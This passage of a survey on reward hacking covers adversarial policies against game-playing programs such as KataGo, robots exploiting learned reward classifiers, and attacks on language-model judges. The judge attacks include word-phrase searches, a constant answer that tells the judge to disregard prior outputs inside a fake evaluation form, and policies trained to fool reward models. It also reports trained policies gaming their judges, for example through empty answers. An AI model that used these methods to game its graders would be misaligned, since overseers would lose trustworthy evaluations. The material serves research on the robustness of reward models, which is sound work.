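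Newer comparisons can have similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies DDPO to a few-step generator, using two human-preference scorers, and notes that its learning curves aren't directly comparable with those of a rival method, because DDPO scores the final image from the full process while the rival scores a one-step prediction.

Black and colleagues compared following a scorer's gradient with changing the generator's weights. For the prompt "wolf", the original model's pictures had an average aesthetic score of 5.95. Universal guidance, which follows the scorer's gradient while drawing each picture but leaves the weights alone, raised the average to 6.14. DDPO, which changes the weights without using the scorer's gradient, raised it to 6.63 after 20,000 queries. The test covered only one prompt and used guidance settings recommended for a different task, but the result fits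 the idea that changing what a generator tends to produce can matter more than access to the scorer's gradient.

A high score from either method is weak evidence of quality. Clark and colleagues trained one model on HPSv2, a human-preference scorer, and another on PickScore, a similar scorer with different training data, then rated both with HPSv2. The original generator scored 0.270. Training on HPSv2 raised this to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. Some of the gap may come from differences in taste between the two groups of annotators, and some from exploits that work on only one scorer. To separate these, researchers could start both methods from the same weights, stop at the same learned score and ask people to rate the pictures. The ratings could also help show whether using the scorer's gradient leads to worse exploits or only reaches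 them faster.

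## Trained opponents and robots facing learned judges

An image generator produces every pixel its scorer receives. A board-game program can only make legal moves, and a robot can only send motor commands, so neither can print a sticker or choose the colour of a pixel. Such policies have still repeatedly found errors to exploit when researchers trained them by trial and error against fixed neural networks.

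### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used games between two simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. Other researchers had already trained both players for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which programs learn by playing against earlier versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, which they call the victim, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

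The new blocker, the adversary, observed the positions of both bodies but had no access to the victim's weights or activations. It controlled its own joints and got one reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative otherwise. It learned with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Since the victim never changed, it was part of the adversary's environment.

The best of five adversaries won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but lost 78% against the normal blocker, up from 47%. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it.

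Blockers that moved randomly or not at all were also unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1% of games, so training must have found postures that were particularly bad for this runner.

Tighter constraints made the attack less reliable. In a sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents won. The attack did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies. The adversary then controlled 15 of the numbers that the victim observed, instead of 24, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that this made the victim safer. But four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of controlling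 fewer numbers.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. New adversaries then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original runner, but they won by lying where the runner would trip over them. The retraining may therefore have fixed the runner's confusion without making it much harder to beat.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

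The humanoids were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses could have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in "visits", and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

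The adversary's only moves were to place a stone or pass. It had no access to KataGo's weights or gradients, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. A chatbot in ordinary training can't similarly test half-written responses on the reward model.

The first successful adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a hand-written rule restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the protected version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute.

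This adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it hadn't become good at Go.

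Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The strategy transferred much better when a person used it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The exploit is therefore a general strategy that works from many positions rather than a precise sequence of moves.

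KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a KataGo version using only 32 visits could beat the original adversary in all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it started winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the vulnerability. The table shows the results of the main attacks.

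| Go program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same | same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same | same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
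| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same | same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows, but none of them stopped new adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computing as its victim. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computing, but a defence against one version of the ring attack often failed against another that a human would consider almost the same. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

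### What a view inside the victim adds

The adversaries so far learned from the victim's behaviour or from its network's outputs. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much adversaries gain from seeing more of the victim's network. They trained 20 players in a simulated football game, froze them, and trained adversaries against each for 50 million time steps. Some adversaries saw only the pitch. Others also saw the victim's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing, its network's last-layer activations, or all of these.

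In Casper and colleagues' experiments, all the adversaries with extra information did better than those without it. The ones that saw the activations reached in 5 million steps the level that the others reached in 50 million, and then continued to improve. However, this doesn't measure the value of an input gradient, because every adversary still learned by trial and error and had no way to compute which action would hurt the victim most.

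A policy trained on a reward model's scores is more like the adversaries that observed only the pitch. Those adversaries still learned, but more slowly.

### How far the games resemble reward models

These experiments are evidence by analogy, because the network under attack is a player and its output isn't used as a reward. The reward comes from the rules of the game, so a blocker that makes the runner fall over has really won, whereas a chatbot that exploits a reward model gets a high score for a bad response. The experiments show that trial and error can find serious errors in a fixed neural network through a narrow set of actions, without the network's gradient, but they don't show a policy exploiting the model that rewards it.

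The search was easier for these adversaries than it would be for a chatbot because they could react to the victim throughout a game, had no KL penalty, and only needed to be good at beating one victim. The Go adversary also began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, leaving it with little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. This provided the kind of intermediate reward that makes a rare exploit reachable, but developers don't normally train a chatbot against a series of increasingly strong reward models.

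In other ways, the games were harder. The victims had already trained through self-play against opponents that were trying to beat them, which had probably removed the easiest exploits. The humanoid adversaries also received only a win or a loss from each game, while a reward model gives graded scores that can show whether a response is getting closer to an exploit.

### A hand in front of the camera

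Robots trained on learned rewards test this more directly, because the network being fooled is the judge. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula for this kind of reward model. Chatbots' reward models use the same formula, except that here a clip's score is the sum of the scores for its time steps.

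OpenAI's blog post about this work describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A single camera gives little information about depth, so one ordinary movement was enough to hide the gap between the hand and the object, even though the hand couldn't set individual pixels.

This exploit also fooled the people who made the comparisons. The reward model may have predicted their choices correctly, in which case the labels were wrong and more comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have corrected the error. The hand is therefore good evidence that a policy that can only issue motor commands can find a misleading view, but weaker evidence that it can find errors that only the reward model makes.

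### Success classifiers and the states they have never seen

A simpler judge is a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. Training also requires examples of failure, which developers often collect from a robot that moves randomly. A trained policy soon reaches situations that a random one never does, and the classifier can be badly wrong in those situations.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a remedy known as VICE, which keeps adding the policy's own states to the examples of failure:

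1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to tell these states from the examples of success.
3. Update the policy to raise the classifier's score, then repeat.

This also labels real successes as failures once the policy starts to achieve them. But suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states. In a state that is equally common in both sets, its best estimate is 0.5, while in a state that only the policy visits, it is 0. An exploit that looks different from every success therefore loses its reward after the policy has used it for a while, and a real success keeps some. (VICE uses a slightly different formula that also takes account of how likely the policy was to choose each action.)

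In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. Policies trained on a fixed classifier ended 2.71 metres from the goal on average, compared with 0.64 for VICE. Fu and colleagues also tried a reward that correctly detected when the robot was at the goal, and those policies ended 1.61 metres away. That reward had no errors to exploit, so VICE must have beaten it for another reason, probably because VICE gave partial credit for getting closer. The fixed classifier's poor result may also be partly due to a lack of useful guidance rather than exploitation.

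VICE needed millions of time steps and thousands of pictures of success, too many for most real robots. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, cut the number of time steps by training the policy and the classifier on stored data from earlier versions of the policy. They also needed fewer pictures, because the robot occasionally asked a person whether an image showed a success. It asked about the image that the classifier rated most likely to show one. This worked better than asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, because training pushes the policy toward the classifier's false positives but not toward its false negatives.

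The methods were tested on a real robot arm whose only input was camera images, with 80 pictures of success and 25 to 75 questions per task. Each figure is the success rate over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

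Singh and colleagues blame exploitation for the failures of fixed classifiers, and the results fit this, since both remedies target false positives. But a success rate of 0% doesn't show what score the policy got. In their simulated door-opening task, training with a correct reward given only for success also failed in nearly every run, so some of the policies trained on fixed classifiers may simply have lacked guidance.

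### Reward models that watch video

Newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge many tasks from written instructions. These models make ordinary mistakes that a policy can come across by accident. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on such a model's judgments earned increasing reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it, because the model often reported success too early and the policy learned to trigger those false reports.

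Other weaknesses are out of the policy's reach. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies how rewording an instruction changes the reward for the same movement. A robot can't reword its instruction to get a higher reward, although it may still learn the wrong behaviour if the wording it is given produces misleading rewards.

The most careful test comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores each attempt from eight frames. The simulator recorded which drawers moved. They also trained policies on the simulator's record of success, then ran the trained policies on a real robot.

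| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

("Wrong drawer" covers attempts that opened the upper drawer and failed to open the middle one.)

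Training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate but also made it much more likely to open the wrong drawer, a problem the success rate alone would not reveal. RoboReward-8B, a reward model from the *RoboReward* project, had the same effect. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures achieved very little and scored low.

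Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exp(*r*/β) formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. When β is large, exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β, so after rescaling, the probability of an outcome with an average score of *r* is multiplied by about 1 + (*r* − *m*)/β, where *m* is the average score of all attempts. Under the starting policy, *m* was 0.32, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61. Both outcomes scored far above *m*, so both should become more common, even though successes scored slightly higher. The remaining failures averaged about 0.18, and training replaced them with successes and wrong-drawer attempts.

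Luo and colleagues also used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The starting policy chose between the cubes by position, so the main alternative to stacking the wrong cube was stacking the right one. They predicted that Robometer would encourage the error in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they fell from 18% to zero.

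The exploit easily met the conditions for being found. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, and each training run scored 5,040 attempts, so even at the starting rate it would have sampled the exploit about 700 times. The experiment is strong evidence that training amplifies errors a policy already makes. It provides little evidence about whether a robot could find a rare movement that produces a meaningless but high-scoring video, and it didn't test for one, since it sorted every attempt into success, wrong object or other failure.

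Penalising the exploit directly, by giving no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too. Luo and colleagues instead used the simulator to return every object the instruction didn't name to its original place after each attempt. They then redrew the video frames and scored them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer looked the same as doing nothing. Policies trained on these scores opened the wrong drawer in 16.0% of simulated attempts and 10.8% of attempts on the real robot, close to the results for policies trained on the simulator's own record. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training because a real robot can't undo its side effects before the camera records them.

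## Direct attacks on language reward models

Unlike a robot, a language model can in principle submit any input to its scorer, but in practice it submits only what it is likely to write. Researchers can remove this restriction by editing text directly instead of training a policy to produce it. They can also restore it in stages, for example by allowing only English words or only text that a language model would probably write.

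### How a gradient search edits text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only swap a token for another token. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the score has a gradient with respect to those numbers. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes the standard search, greedy coordinate gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a string of tokens attached to the text, and each round works as follows:

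1. Compute the gradient *g* of the score at every position in the string, which takes one backward pass.
2. Estimate the effect of replacing token *a* with token *v* as *g* · (E(v) − E(a)), where E(v) and E(a) are the two embeddings.
3. Run a sample of the most promising swaps through the scorer.
4. Make the swap that gives the best actual score, then start again.

The third step is necessary because the estimate treats the score as linear, which is unreliable for a change as large as a token swap. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ten-token string allows 1.28 million single swaps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which attacks text classifiers to defend them, checks 128 swaps per round. The gradient therefore reduces the swaps the attacker has to check to about one in 10,000.

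*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) adapts this search to language-model judges. Kwa and colleagues also used gradients in their search on the reward model Starling, but gained only about 2.6 points. Several of the most successful attacks on judges don't use gradients.

### Phrases that raise almost any score

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's score for any text they were added to. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average score most, and repeated this to build phrases of up to four words. They used 40 machine-written summaries to find one set of phrases and 24 chat replies to find another. With a list of 100,000 words, choosing each word would take four million scores on the summaries, about eight times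 the 512,000 samples in the training run imagined earlier.

The judge was FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter language model prompted to rate texts from 1 to 5. Four-word attack phrases raised its average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 on summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 on chat replies. An attacked summary ranked 1.03 on average among the 16 summaries of the same article, so it nearly always came first. The phrases consist mostly of rare words of praise and don't form sentences.

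Raina and colleagues also tried to improve the finished phrases with the gradient search, but it made the average rank on summaries worse, from 1.03 to 2.42. This shows that an attacker can manage without gradients, but not that gradients are useless, because the phrases had almost no room for improvement.

The phrases transferred unevenly to other judges. On summaries, the four words raised the average score given by Llama2-7B from 3.74 to 4.44 but slightly lowered the scores given by Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The attacks on chat replies transferred better.

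The attacks were much less effective when FlanT5-xl compared two texts than when it scored each one separately. The best phrase raised an attacked summary's chance of winning from 50% to only 57.1%. Fixing the order of the texts made little difference, so the need for a phrase to work in either position doesn't seem to explain much of this resistance. A chatbot's reward model scores each response separately, so it is more like the vulnerable set-up. On the other hand, UniEval, a model trained specifically to score summaries, resisted these attacks better than the prompted judges did, except when rating fluency.

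A common way to detect such attacks is to measure perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives the tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. Raina and colleagues tested this method on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. For one two-word phrase, the best threshold caught 98.8% of the attacked summaries, but only 53.9% of the texts it flagged were attacked, compared with 50% if it had flagged everything. The phrase was hard to detect because two odd words barely change the perplexity of a whole summary.

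### A constant answer that wins benchmarks

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked language model judges with a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every instruction. Their main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with reference answers on 805 instructions. Answers containing only self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of the time.

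An answer written by hand to imitate the judge's form had a win rate of 76.8%. It contains a command to disregard the outputs so far, followed by a fake instruction with two blank answers. The judge tends to pick the first of two identical answers, and the fake form is laid out so that this choice favours the null model. Because the answer is short, correcting for the judge's preference for long answers raised its win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%.

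Zheng and colleagues then added a prefix of arbitrary tokens to the answer and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They ran the search for 384 steps on ten public instructions, without seeing the benchmark's own. The corrected win rate rose to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. An optimized string without the fake form did not work on GPT-4.

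The hand-written answer did worse with two Llama 3 judges than with GPT-4, possibly because they follow instructions less well. It won only 2.9% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. After 8,192 steps of random search starting from that answer, the win rates were 95.4% and 95.1%. Random search therefore defeated these judges almost completely, as it did the image classifiers.

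### Searching among likely continuations

Reward-guided decoding restricts the search to text that a language model might plausibly write. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used it on reward models built from Mistral-7B and trained on two datasets about harmful requests. To find bad answers with high scores, they trained a language model to prefer the responses that annotators had rejected. At each step, the search took this model's five most likely next tokens and chose among them by adding the reward model's score for the text so far to a bonus for more probable tokens.

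The method found bad answers with high scores, but in the charts it did no better at this than random edits or asking a language model to change a chosen attribute. It had a clear advantage only at finding good answers with low scores, which a policy has no incentive to write. Allowing ten or more tokens per step found more high-scoring bad answers but made the text less readable. The reward models were also weak to begin with. They scored the rejected answer at least as high as the preferred one on 37% of unmodified test pairs in one dataset and 31% in the other, so the search probably contributed little to some of the successful attacks.

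In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) ran a similar search on current judges that compare an answer with a reference solution and output "Yes" or "No". For each of 50 questions, the search starts with the 300 tokens to which the judge model assigns the highest probability as the first token of a solution. It extends them one token at a time, up to seven tokens, keeping fewer candidates at each successive length, then submits every candidate to the judge as a complete answer.

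The tests covered six general-purpose judges with 3 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, over 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. This measure favors the attacker, who gets hundreds of attempts per question. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the best single string worked on 32.7% of questions, the best 70 together on 71%, and all 936 on 99.85%.

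The strings worked less well when Li and colleagues added them to an ordinary wrong answer instead of replacing the answer with them. The success rate was 58.1% against Omni-Judge, a specialised judge of mathematics, and at most 23% against judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. Strings found on a 3-billion-parameter judge also raised scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model that rates responses from 1 to 5. Of the bad responses, 80.9% scored at least 4 with the strings, compared with 37.7% without them.

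| Attack | Permitted text | Target | Result | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, random baseline | 2,048 random tokens | top-ranked reward model | 0% beat GPT-5's answers | gibberish |
| Zheng and colleagues, random search | any tokens, then a fixed answer | GPT-4 judge | 86.5% wins | partly gibberish |
| Same | same | Llama-3-70B judge | 95.1% wins | partly gibberish |
| Zheng and colleagues, hand-written | a fixed answer | GPT-4 judge | 76.8% wins | odd, but passes a perplexity filter |
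| Raina and colleagues | four English words after a summary | FlanT5-xl judge | score rises from 3.73 to 4.74 | real words, no grammar |
| Li and colleagues, replacement | one to seven likely tokens | six judges | over 90% in 22 of 24 tests | perplexity of 1 to 100 |
| Li and colleagues, appended | same strings after a wrong answer | Qwen and Gemma judges | at most 23% | same strings |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | five likeliest tokens per step | Mistral-7B reward models | similar to simpler edits | mostly fluent |

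The rows measure different kinds of success on different targets, so the table can't show how much each restriction hinders an attacker. It does show that exploits remain even when the text is restricted to likely continuations.

The results also suggest how common exploits are. Zhang and colleagues scored 800 random sequences and none beat GPT-5's answer, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.4% of such sequences would. The search by Li and colleagues ran at most 34,500 tests across 50 questions and yielded the 936 strings for Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that at least 2.7% of the likely openings fooled the judge on some question. The targets differ, but exploits could well be more common among short, plausible strings than among long, random ones.

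### What it would cost a policy to copy a string

Suppose an attack string has 20 tokens and the base policy gives each a probability of 1 in 128,000, as if it were choosing at random from its vocabulary. The whole string has a probability of about 1 in 10^102. A policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of 20 × ln 128,000, or about 235 nats, from the base policy. The divergence would be the same if the string followed an otherwise normal response, because only the added tokens contribute to it. With a KL penalty of 0.1 per nat, the string would have to raise the score by 23.5 points to offset the penalty.

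Real attack strings can be even less probable. Li and colleagues measured perplexities of 10^6 to 10^8 for gradient-based attack strings, far above the 128,000 that choosing tokens at random would give. At those values, a 20-token string has a negative log-probability of 276 to 368 nats. The strings from their own search had a perplexity of 1 to 100, or at most 4.6 nats per token. The table uses these measured values and the earlier run of 512,000 samples.

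| String | KL to always write it | Expected hits in 512,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, perplexity 1,000,000 | 276 nats | under 10^−100 |
| 20 tokens, each 1 in 128,000 | 235 nats | under 10^−90 |
| 20 tokens, perplexity 100 | 92 nats | under 10^−30 |
| 7 tokens, perplexity 100 | 32 nats | 0.000000005 |
| 7 tokens, perplexity 10 | 16 nats | 0.05 |
| 3 tokens, perplexity 10 | 6.9 nats | 512 |

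A readable string can still be hard to find. A particular seven-token string at a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in ten million, so it would probably never appear in the run. But one working string is enough for a policy to exploit the reward model, and if 936 different strings each had that probability, the run would contain about 48 of them. The density of exploits among likely outputs therefore matters more than the probability of any one string.

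The constant answer that beat GPT-4 is also hard to reach because it is about 200 tokens long. Even if the base policy gave each of those tokens a probability of one half, a policy that always wrote the answer would have a KL divergence of about 139 nats from the base policy. A policy would be more likely to learn a general behavior that gets undeserved high scores from the judge in many wordings than to reproduce an exact text of that length.

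These figures hold only if the policy being trained would assign the strings about the same probability as the model used to measure them. Li and colleagues measured perplexity with the model used for the search, Raina and colleagues with Mistral-7B, and the other two groups with GPT-2, a much older model. None of these studies reports how probable its attack strings are under the base policy of a training run. Measuring this would take little compute, because it only requires running the base policy on each prompt and string. For strings used as complete answers, the measurement should include the probability that the policy ends its answer after the string.

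Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model won't guide training towards odd text as long as the base policy doesn't produce any. This is true of best-of-n but less certain for reinforcement learning, where the policy's outputs can change gradually.

### When training was run against the same judges

Li and colleagues also trained policies against some of these judges without showing the policies any attack strings. Most runs used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the judge Qwen3-30B. On MATH, the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers in five of ten runs. Across these runs and ten more on grade-school mathematics, 88% of the wrongly approved answers were empty. The direct search covered only strings of one to seven tokens, which excluded empty answers. Only about 2% of the wrongly approved answers resembled the strings found by that search.

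Training against two other judges gave the opposite of what the direct attacks would suggest. On MATH, strings found on other judges fooled Omni-Judge on 99.4% of questions. But a policy trained against Omni-Judge never wrote the kind of string that fools it, and the judge rejected the empty and malformed answers that the policy did write. The same attack fooled general-verifier on no MATH questions, yet all five training runs against it failed, with about half of the responses wrong but approved. When a response broke off before giving an answer, general-verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response.

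This is strong evidence that the success rate of a direct attack can poorly predict what training will exploit, although it comes from a few judges and mostly from one small policy. The attack on general-verifier used strings borrowed from other judges, and a different attack that imitated the verifier's prompt did fool it on 32 of 100 MATH questions. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, still got between 96 and 191 wrong answers approved in each of three training runs against Qwen3-30B.

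The discovered strings were still useful for defence. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to reject them, the average number of wrongly approved answers on MATH fell from 655 to 42 per run, and the model almost stopped approving empty answers. The training data also included realistic wrong answers, so the attack strings may not account for all of the improvement.

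## Policies trained on purpose to fool reward models

A direct attack can find a bad text that scores well, but a policy would have to learn to write it. Two groups have trained language models to do this. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which rewards a policy for responses that one reward model scores well and another scores badly. Zhang and colleagues, who produced the gibberish story about the girl and her dog, used a method called TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack). Both groups used reinforcement learning on scores alone and succeeded on most of the prompts they tried. But Adv-RM's policy had a second reward model to guide it and TOMPA's had a scrambled vocabulary, neither of which is part of an ordinary run.

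### Rewarding disagreement between two reward models

To train a policy to write bad answers with high scores, researchers need some way to tell it which answers are bad. Human labels would be expensive, so Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model. Call the model under attack the target and the other one the comparison model. After rescaling both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they set the policy's reward like this:

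- If the target scores a response above the base policy's average for that prompt, the reward is the target's score minus λ times the comparison model's score.
- If not, the reward is the target's score minus a constant, which is large enough that clearing the threshold always pays more.

They tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Suppose λ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An excellent answer that both models score at +2 gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. A terrible answer that the target scores at +0.2 and the comparison model at −3 gets 0.2 + 30 = 30.2. Once a response clears the threshold, the policy gains far more by lowering the comparison model's score than by raising the target's.

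The policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and was trained with a policy-gradient algorithm that compares four responses to each prompt. The published objective has no KL penalty. Training took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, which matches an ordinary policy run in the same set-up.

Bukharin and colleagues then kept only the responses that the target scored above the threshold and that the two models disagreed about by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they typically did for the base policy's responses. This filter assumes that strong disagreement indicates a bad response. To check, they compared disagreement with the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model that served as the gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 among the base policy's responses and −0.70 among the adversary's. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of low quality only when it was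 extreme.

The method's success depends on its filter, its threshold, and how it weights the two models. In a synthetic test, the full version succeeded 92.9% of the time on the stricter of two success measures, described below. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter and to 16.4% when the two models had equal weight. Without the threshold, the attack never succeeded, presumably because the policy could earn its reward with text that both models scored badly.

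### What the success rates measure

In the synthetic test, the target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels from the gold model. The comparison model was a copy trained on the same data in a different order. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of responses that the target and the gold model rank in opposite orders. This can happen by chance when the responses are about equally good.

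The strict criterion requires the target to score the response above the base policy's average while the gold model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. If the gold scores follow a bell curve, such a response is in the worst 2.5%. Adv-RM met both criteria on all 128 test prompts. These success rates are per prompt. The adversary wrote four responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the one with the greatest disagreement.

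Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three much larger reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench, a public test. They had no gold model for these, so they used only the standard criterion and asked people and two language models which response was better. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced a response, compared 50 pairs per method. The language models judged responses to 128 prompts and saw each pair in both orders. A preference counted only if it was the same both times. The table gives the success rates.

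| Target | Judge | TextFooler | Policy trained three times too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | people | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 32% | 99% |
| Same | Llama 405B | 2% | 14% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | people | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 7% | 71% |
| Same | Llama 405B | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | people | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |
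| Same | DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 23% | 76% |
| Same | Llama 405B | 2% | 19% | 82% |

The paper's introduction claims success rates of over 80%, but the human judgements put Nemotron 340B slightly below that. The judges also disagreed. On Llama-Nemotron 70B, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too. Requiring a consistent preference probably also lowered the number of confirmed attacks.

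Each target had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly in some cases involving the Skywork model, but not between the two Nemotron models. These exploits therefore look more like quirks of individual models than a bias that many reward models share, such as a preference for length.

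TextFooler is an older attack on text classifiers that replaces words with synonyms. The researchers generated dozens of edited versions of each response and chose the one whose score from the target rose the most. In the synthetic test, this succeeded on 18.8% of prompts by the standard criterion and on none by the strict one. That makes sense because a good answer with a few synonyms swapped is still fairly good. StyleAdv, which rewrites a response in a style such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose, never succeeded by either criterion. Both attacks were built to change a classifier's output while preserving the meaning of the text, so they are poorly suited to producing terrible responses.

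### The policy that just trained for too long

The most informative comparison is with a policy that was not trained to be adversarial. Bukharin and colleagues trained this policy to raise the target reward model's score, found the step at which it performed best, and continued training for three times as long, which was 150 steps in the synthetic test and 240 with the large reward models.

In the synthetic test, the overtrained policy succeeded on 7.6% of prompts by the standard criterion and 1.3% by the strict one, while Adv-RM succeeded on 100% by both. The overtrained policy's responses were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting, and weren't necessarily worse than the base policy's.

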